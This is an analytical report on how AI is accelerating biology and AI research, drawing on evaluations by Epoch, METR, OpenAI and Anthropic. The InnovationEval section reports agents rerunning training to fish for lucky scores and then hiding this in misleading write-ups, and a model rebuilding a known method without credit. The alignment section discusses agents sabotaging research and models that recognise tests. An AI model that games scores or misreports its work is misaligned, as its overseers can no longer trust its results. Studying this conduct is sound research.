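The protein MYC goes out of control in most cancers, and researchers have tried for decades to block it with a drug. One evening in July 2026, Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, gave the problem to Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses. By morning it had read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them, as Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) recounts from a feature in *Nature*.

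Co-Scientist's remaining idea was to stick together the clusters of proteins that switch on the gene for MYC, until the cell could no longer read the DNA. A company co-founded by Pertl's supervisor was trying to do the opposite and dissolve the clusters. A colleague of Pertl's said the group had never thought of anything like Co-Scientist's idea.

Pertl and her colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting the system. It had treated the clusters as the drug instead of the target, and as always switching genes on, when some switch them off. A novice would probably have missed these errors. Without the corrections, the system would have produced 108 answers to the wrong question, much like the specification errors in Aletheia's sweep of the Erdős problems.

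Weeks later, Pertl ran the request again and told Co-Scientist to keep to the time and budget of a doctorate. It found no viable hypothesis. The first run had not taken these limits into account, and an idea generated in one night may still need more years or money than a student has.

A drug that has reached patients shows how long the later stages take. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on that target. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for safety studies, a stage it reached in 2021. The first placebo-controlled results in patients with the disease appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, about four years later.

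That trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Designing the molecule faster with AI would not have shortened the 12 weeks of treatment, and doctors would want to follow patients with a chronic disease for much longer before relying on the result.

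### Fewer slow steps

AI could speed up biology by reducing how often researchers have to grow cells, even if the cells grow no faster. The best figures on this come from protein binders, which are designed to stick to a chosen target and are a common starting point for drugs. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs bound to their targets, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical.

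Suppose a laboratory makes and tests designs in batches of ten. If each design works with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that a batch contains at least one binder is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰.

The chance of at least one success in a batch is about 72% when *q* is 12% and 97% when it is 30%. At the lower rate, more than a quarter of batches fail completely and the laboratory has to start another round, while at the higher rate almost none fail. Each round takes as long as before, but the project needs fewer of them.

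The company reported these results itself and compared them with typical campaigns, not with experts working on the same 15 targets. That matters because some targets are much easier than others. Binding is also an early and fairly quick test, and a protein that binds well can still fail as a drug because it is toxic or doesn't reach the right tissue.

AI may also help researchers choose which genes or mechanisms to study. The blog Noahpinion quotes OpenAI on a project in which thousands of agents examined an atlas showing how disabling different genes affects cells across the mouse brain. OpenAI's team estimated that people would have needed months to a year for a comparable analysis. The agents reproduced earlier human findings. They also rated how new and valuable each lead was, and their ratings agreed with those of experts who rated the leads blind, so the agents can sort a backlog of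 leads roughly as an expert would. Researchers still have to test the proposed mechanisms to find out whether either set of ratings predicts which ones are true.

A laboratory could measure this directly. Its scientists and an AI system could each rank the same backlog of hypotheses. The laboratory could then test the top ten from each list, without telling the experimenters which list each hypothesis came from. If more of the AI's choices were confirmed, the AI would be raising *q*.

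Simulation could save even more, because a good enough one replaces the experiment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a wave of "virtual cell" models from 2025, which aim to predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes without laboratory work. In the earlier invented example, the large saving depended on the simulation and the experiment making independent mistakes. A model trained on laboratory data can inherit the flaws of those experiments. It also has the least data about the cells and drugs that researchers understand least.

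Biological data may matter more than general ability for simulating biology. The Stanford report notes that a genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one with 40 billion, and that a protein model with 111 million beat previous leading methods on a standard test. These results would be surprising if training larger models were enough to improve biological simulation. Hall reports that the data to train simulations of larger and more complex experiments is hard to obtain, so laboratories will have to do many of the slow experiments first.

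Noahpinion makes a broader case for optimism. It argues that companies can copy AI agents as fast as they can build data centres, so the number of trained researchers no longer limits science, and that AI could remove most of the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it. More agents would let a field examine more questions at once. But the blog also describes the theoretical part of the research cycle as typically short, so removing it can't save much time in most projects. The new agents would also need access to laboratories, and the number of patients would still limit medical studies.

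Codreanu expects AI to speed up discovery most where researchers can test hypotheses on a computer. This fits the special-case reading better than the forerunner reading, though he has studied how scientists work, not how good future simulations will be. Zitnik, reviewing biomedicine, reported that laboratories had confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence for the full loop, in which a system uses one experiment's result to revise its hypothesis and plan the next experiment, was still often anecdotal.

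Drug development could benefit greatly from better choices of which drugs to test, even if trials stay slow. Historically, about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials has won approval. If AI doubled that rate, companies would need about five programmes for each approved drug instead of ten, and could spend the savings on other diseases. Each successful programme would still take about as long, because testing whether a drug prevents relapse for two years requires following patients for two years.

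## Controlled tests of AI agents doing machine-learning research

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so an AI agent can design one, start it and read the result without waiting for a laboratory. In that respect, AI research resembles mathematics more than biology. But only some parts of an AI research project can be scored easily, and agents have done much better on those than on the rest.

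### The parts of an AI research project

Suppose a researcher wants a better way to train language models. The work divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the project | What the researcher has to find out | Is there a cheap score? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Which weakness of current training is worth fixing | No, and the answer may take years to emerge |
| Forming an idea | What change might fix it | Not until somebody tests the idea |
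| Writing the code | Whether the program runs and does what the idea requires | Mostly, since tests catch crashes, though not every misunderstanding |
| Small experiment | Whether the change helps a small model | Yes, within hours, but with some random variation |
| Full-scale training | Whether it still helps a large model | There is a score, but it is very expensive |
| Interpretation | Why the change helped, and whether it is new | No, this takes expert readers |

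A gain in a small experiment can disappear in a full-scale run. The change may have taught the small model something that a large one learns anyway, or the researcher may have tuned the settings to suit the small model. The gain may also have been luck, because training runs with the same method rarely get exactly the same score.

Some methods really are better at small scale and worse at large scale. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as a power of the computing *C* used to train it:

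error = *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

In an invented example, *C* is measured in multiples of the small experiment's computing, the old method has *A* = 1 and *α* = 0.05, and the new method has *A* = 0.97 and *α* = 0.045. In the small experiment, where *C* = 1, the new method's error is 3% lower. With about 440 times as much computing, the two methods have equal error, and with 10,000 times as much, the new method's error is 1.6% higher. An experiment at one size measures only *A*. To estimate *α*, the researcher has to train models of several sizes, which takes more computing.

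Researchers therefore test ideas in stages. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide to research with AI agents, tells the agents to change one variable per experiment and to go from quick sanity checks to full benchmarks. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas for one chip-hour each, the best 50 for 100 chip-hours each, and the best five for 5,000 each. The total is 31,000 chip-hours, whereas testing every idea at full size would take five million. However, the laboratory loses any idea that does poorly in a small test but would have worked at full size.

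Even with staging, the last five runs use 81% of the computing. The supply of computing therefore limits the testing of ideas by experiment more than it limits the checking of proofs. Checking a proof by computer takes very little computing compared with finding it, so a mathematician with more agents can check everything the agents produce. A laboratory with *M* chip-hours a month can run only *M*/*e* experiments of *e* chip-hours each, however many ideas its agents have. The agents also need chips to run on, and may compete with the experiments for them. Unlike biologists, who can't buy faster-growing cells, AI laboratories can relieve their shortage by buying more chips.

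### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can carry a project from an idea to a working training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agents had to invent a method that improved on a strong existing one, and Epoch compared their gains with those from a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen.

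That paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model that writes a faulty program receives only the signal that it failed. But running the program usually produces an error message too, such as one reporting a division by zero when a list was empty. SDPO adds this message to the model's input and uses what the model would now write to correct its original attempt, piece by piece. Because the corrections come from the model itself, the method needs no stronger model and no separate judge.

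Epoch gave 3,000 chip-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Neither had internet access. They had to propose ideas, write the code, run the training, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

Only Sol improved on the existing method, and Owen and Bye think it did so by copying earlier techniques it had access to. They give two figures for the size of its gain, 35% and 15% of SDPO's. Both come from the same kind of calculation:

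share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

If the baseline scored 40 and SDPO scored 60, for example, closing 35% of the gap would mean a score of 47, and closing 15% would mean a score of 43. The 35% figure is generous because Sol's method made training much slower and Sol also raised its score in ways outside the task. Owen and Bye exclude those gains. With that exclusion and about the same training time for both methods, the figure falls to 15%.

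The excluded gains came from both models repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will average about 1.9 points above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Transcripts show that both models had noted that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

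In the final write-ups, Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of its measurements, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both described their techniques in detail, though the techniques had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye call the write-ups misleading but not directly untrue. A company that used such agents would have to check every result, as the mathematicians did after Aletheia's sweep, and in AI research that may mean paying to repeat the training runs.

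Epoch also tested models that probably had access to the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were released after Epoch had built the task, and both showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention the method in its account. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published result.

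Astra and Fable failed even when given the idea, which matters for interpreting the 15%. Their failures show that agents struggle not only to come up with ideas but also to turn a known idea into a method that trains well, perhaps because so much depends on small choices that a paper leaves out.

An important weakness of the test is that it compares the agents with SDPO, a human idea that worked. Most human researchers with the same budget and starting point would probably not have matched SDPO either, and Epoch's summary gives no score for people who tried. InnovationEval therefore shows that the agents fell well short of a successful human project, but not that they were worse than a typical one. Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so if those limits applied in Epoch's test, an unrestricted version might have scored higher.

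### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a question, whereas InnovationEval gave them a number to raise. The study used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent received each paper's central question, and the researchers who had spent months on that question graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

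One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when data in a table differ from what a model learned from, which can make the model's predictions unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its running costs, further credit for experiments and full web access.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done nearly all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

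The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. The problems began when an idea failed its first test. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and then spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion.

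Both agents left more than half of their budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such AI reviewers might one day supply a reward for training agents to do research. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft, so it had a low *f*, the chance of accepting a bad paper in the generate-and-check model. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and the experiment gives no estimate of *s*, the chance of accepting a good paper. If *s* were zero too, the agent would never receive a reward in training. One of the outside AI reviewers was too lenient and recommended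 accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents did not inflate their results. They dropped their exciting initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Some of the smaller agents they delegated work to made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The difference may come from the task. Rerunning an experiment until it gives a higher number helps only if someone is scoring that number, and these agents expected a critical reader.

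Two papers are a very small sample. An agent with a 78% chance of writing an acceptable paper would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time, so the rejections alone don't rule out a fairly capable agent. The logs are stronger evidence, since they show the same errors of judgement in both projects. Kirgis and colleagues also reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a better set of real data but also made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

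The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues add that several of their core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that has since become public, so that others can judge.

An agent that can't complete a research project may still speed it up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant.

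### Tasks with an exact score

Agents look far more capable when the task is to make a program faster. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and measures how much they speed it up. Anthropic reports that the speed-up has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times over successive models. A quick test run produces an exact score, so the agent can tell whether each change helped.

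The models in InnovationEval also had a score, but achieved little. This is partly because the starting points left different amounts of room for improvement. Code that can be made 52 times faster was very inefficient to begin with. METR's agents gained far less on nanoGPT, where people had already spent two years improving the record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that apparent gains by two older models in that test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise.

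The kind of change also matters. A programmer can often speed up code with standard techniques, such as removing repeated calculations or using the chip's memory better, and each one helps a little by itself. SDPO, by contrast, depended on noticing that training was discarding information in error messages. Until somebody has that idea and makes it work, the score doesn't show that they are getting closer, which was Keles's objection to Wei's law.

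The 52-fold figure is therefore good evidence that agents can take over code tuning, but not that they can invent training methods. Because tuning is only one part of a project, the figure is also a poor guide to how much faster a company's research would go.

Even in engineering, agents' success varies more than the shadow evaluations suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for the company's agents of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The academic projects were small and started from scratch, whereas an agent at OpenAI must work with large systems that many people have built over years.

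### METR's November update

METR compared the two kinds of task within one set of tests. It rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time human testers need. On its original tasks, that length had doubled about every four months for leading models, or roughly eightfold each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

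According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

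These results agree with the shadow evaluations and come from a different organisation, so the scepticism of Kirgis's team is less likely to explain its findings. However, the two could share a bias, because both rely on experts' opinions of open-ended work, and experts can be too harsh on ideas unlike their own.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that METR's earlier charts greatly exaggerated the length of the real research tasks AI can complete, because benchmarks need tasks with a clear pass or fail and real work is messier. OpenAI's internal figures support him on the current gap between benchmark results and real work, but they cover only a few months, so they are weaker support for his view that the gap will keep growing.

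Low scores have also been a poor guide to how models will perform in the near future, as happened with Riemann-Bench in mathematics. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have. The evidence from this autumn shows which parts of AI research are hardest for agents, but not how long they will stay hard.

### Alignment research with a measure

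Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Success is harder to define in this field than in other AI research. A program's speed can be timed, but a model that answers honestly in every test might be honest or might have learned to recognize the tests.

Some alignment failures are easy to measure. There are public benchmarks for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, tested whether agents could reduce ten such failures. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

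The best methods substantially reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimising for, in audits conducted over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks make it less likely that the agents had only found a trick to raise the scores. The test on larger models is especially useful because gains at small scale can easily vanish in larger models, though a company's largest model is far more than 4.7 times the size of a laboratory model.

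Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to design methods for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results, which suggests that the agents didn't need human guidance on this kind of problem.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage because the people had only one attempt at a method, while the agents could test and revise theirs. Choosing the best of many attempts is a large advantage even if people's and agents' methods are equally good on average. But an employer might not mind this difference, because if agents can cheaply make and test 20 attempts while a person makes one, the agents' best method is still the better one to use.

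Kirgis and colleagues list another success of this kind, by Wen and others, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. This task stands in for the future problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The agents could make progress because the researchers already knew the right answers and could score the strong model against them, but people supervising a more capable system would not have those answers.

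### Failures that nobody can measure

In all of these experiments, someone had already named the failure, decided what counted as an instance of it and built a test. Those steps are a large part of alignment research, and they resemble the tasks on which agents have done worst. Designing a test for a new kind of failure means creating a new evaluation, and METR's researchers found none of the models' evaluations useful.

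*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the work or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation. The paper focuses instead on a less obvious danger, in which convincing research contains a serious error that neither people nor agents notice, and everyone wrongly believes the next system is safe.

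Alignment research includes "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success, such as deciding whether several weak pieces of evidence add up to a good reason to trust a model. The argument is that because people find many of these tasks hard to supervise, agents will make systematic errors on them that survive review, and more review won't necessarily help.

A little probability shows why. Suppose a share *b* of serious errors are of a kind that no reviewer can see, and each reviewer independently misses any other error with probability *m*. Then the chance that an error gets past *k* reviewers is

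*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*^*k*.

If *b* is zero and *m* is 10%, five reviewers miss one error in 100,000. If *b* is 5%, they miss at least one in 20, and adding a thousand more reviewers barely lowers that rate. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, are likely to share blind spots.

The argument is about cases where no calculation can show whether an agent is right. How worrying it is depends on how large *b* is, and nobody knows. An optimist can point out that people already depend on research with undetected errors, and that agents might find mistakes that human reviewers have missed for years, as Astra did in the official solutions to a physics test. In that case, though, the physicists could rework the calculation and see that Astra was right.

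A transcript in which a model lies to a user is easy to check, even if agents needed a million attempts to find this failure. Agents that are good at large searches could therefore expose many failures that nobody had thought to measure, much as they have found flaws in software. Researchers could then build a benchmark for each failure.

Showing that no failures remain is much harder. If a model behaves well in *n* randomly chosen conversations, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures a day for a model that has a million daily conversations. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, and a model that could recognise a test might behave differently.

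## Measurements of AI's share of research inside AI companies

In the controlled tests, agents did most of the engineering in a research project but wrote no paper that the reviewers would accept. AI companies still report that agents have sped up their research this year. Both can be true because a company can give agents a lot of work without giving them a whole project.

### OpenAI's success rates

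In a report published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI has to determine afterwards whether each of these tasks succeeded, because nobody designed them as a test. For its first report of this kind, in September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out any whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method in November.

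Leaving out uncertain outcomes could overstate the agents' success rate. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome, and agents succeed at 46% of those. If they succeed at 20% of the 40 with uncertain outcomes, their success rate across all 100 is about 36%.

The tasks researchers delegate may also have changed between March and October. Researchers may learn which tasks agents do badly and stop delegating them, which would raise the success rate even if the models didn't improve. They may also give better models harder tasks, which would lower the rate. OpenAI warned that such changes could explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

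Success rates differ more between kinds of task than they did between March and October. Besides the 79% for monitoring training runs and the 25% for writing the code that serves models, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

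Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success. In mid-August the median researcher's agents used a little over $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October the median was $2,400, and the heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000. Each researcher's agents together worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure the resources put into research, so an agent that works all night on a hopeless approach raises them as much as one that finds something.

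OpenAI tried to measure the agents' value by asking 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep using the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. If a team of ten would give up four people, then six people with agents must do at least as much as ten without, so each person gets at least 1.67 times as much done. But the choice was hypothetical, and people often answer hypothetical questions carelessly.

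In the interviews about ideas, researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some of the people who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said they came up with the main idea themselves, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

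### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic rates AI's role in each piece of work on a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude had reached that level for 26% of the company's measured AI research by August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and had not reached full autonomy in any area measured.

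Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI work. A model may overrate work like its own. If Anthropic also changed the rating model between February and August, that change could account for some of the rise. The company could check this with little effort by having researchers rate a random sample of the work from each month without seeing Claude's ratings. A slightly generous rater could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the exact share is much less certain than the fact that it rose.

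### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Neither company's figures show directly whether its models are improving faster. METR tried to find out for Anthropic, at the company's invitation. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries a German translation of the report, lists what Anthropic let them see:

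- measurements from pretraining and from reinforcement learning, with the computing used for each
- benchmark scores for models it had not released
- its own analyses of how much AI speeds up the work
- its forecasts for a future model

METR also interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is a judgement on which METR's team disagreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

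The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's method of combining a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models include three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7, so part of the finding depends on systems that outsiders can't test.

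METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this number very uncertain too. If that means four-fifths of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at twice its old rate with AI and at 1.2 times its old rate without it. Research acceleration, the ratio of a company's rate of progress to what it would be without AI's help, would then be 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

METR considered other causes of the acceleration before settling on AI. It is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up. According to 80,000 Hours' podcast transcript *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped to start the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The acceleration did begin at about the time Claude became able to write code for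 hours on its own, which is consistent with an effect of AI. One researcher told METR that promising directions had been found because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

Employees' estimates of the benefit are much higher. In informal polls in October, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, roughly double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people gave the answers with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) similarly found that the company had concluded too much from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially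 before AI did all of it.

### The evidence that METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the continued acceleration to AI. METR was allowed to publish its overall conclusions and to say that the cuts mattered. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement much more than they should have to, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret the hidden data.

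Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and worsen the risks. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

That is a sensible reason not to publish training methods, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from a second group of evaluators who are bound to secrecy. The public would learn a good deal from whether the second group agreed with the first, and no method would be revealed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not take payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

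A separate arrangement may produce more information. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and they can publish without prior approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the company may still remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

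The figure of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company reported publicly that the speed-up was below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. By the time 80,000 Hours finished its account, Anthropic had stated in an IPO filing that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because a company selling shares may gain from appearing to progress quickly, but crossing the threshold also commits Anthropic to expensive security measures.

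### Other explanations of the faster progress

The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the apparent acceleration in benchmark scores to a one-time jump. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run usually brings a single jump in ability. If a company's score normally rises ten points a year and one large run adds another five, the score rises 15 points that year. Progress then looks 1.5 times as fast, although the underlying rate has not changed. After allowing for such a jump, Ord estimates that progress has sped up by a factor of about 1.4.

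Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not remove. That may well be true, but Ord cannot examine what was removed. The newest models provide a better answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. These models are evidence against the claim that nothing has sped up, but weaker evidence for choosing between 1.4 and 1.9.

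Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high. The acceleration looks smaller compared with other companies' models. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced by it.

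OpenAI's record suggests a smaller change. On its internal version of the same index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports for the whole industry since late 2024, even though OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of models, so they can't show exactly how much OpenAI has sped up, but they suggest that heavy use of agents has not doubled the pace of progress everywhere.

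Spending is another possible explanation. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed. Their finding need not contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth only in the computing used for training, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

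### How a company can speed up while its agents fail

The pace of research doubles when AI makes half of the work almost instant. This follows from Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of a project when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes work only 10 times faster, it has to cover 56% of the work to double the pace. A company could therefore double its pace while people still chose every question, had every important idea and interpreted every result, provided that those activities used to take no more than half of the time.

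Nor do the agents have to be reliable. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of a task's usual time on instructing an agent and checking its work, and does the task personally if the agent fails. With success rate *s*, the average time is 0.1 + (1 − *s*) of the old time. At OpenAI's rates for three kinds of work this gives:

| Work | Success rate | Average time, as a share of the old | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
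| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 31% | 3.2 |
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 64% | 1.6 |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 85% | 1.2 |

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save a third of the time the work takes, so agents could fall well short on InnovationEval and still be useful to the people who built it or to researchers on any other project. This also fits METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant.

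The same formula shows that the 26% in Anthropic's index can't account for a doubling alone. Even if that work no longer took anyone's time, the speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To reach 2, the other 64% of work in which Claude takes part would have to go 1.6 times faster, with the remaining 10% unchanged. That rate is not implausible, but the calculation assumes that the index measures shares of time rather than counts of tasks.

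The arithmetic can also mislead because the table assumes that a researcher notices every failure within the time set aside for checking. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and such a task may take longer than it would have without the agent.

The amount of work may also change. When experiments become easier to set up, researchers run ones they would otherwise have skipped, as the remark about ten ideas suggests. An extra experiment may sometimes test the best idea, or it may only use up compute.

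Chips are the biggest complication, because faster work by people and agents does not shorten the training runs they wait for. In August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing supply had also grown significantly, so some of the increase would have come without better agents.

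### Naam on real tasks and benchmarks

Naam compares records of real work at OpenAI and Google with what benchmark trends would predict. At Google, agents complete tasks of about nine minutes with 80% success, while benchmark trends predict roughly six hours, or 41 times as long. At OpenAI, they complete tasks of about 16 minutes at the same success rate, while the trends predict roughly nine hours, or 33 times as long. The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

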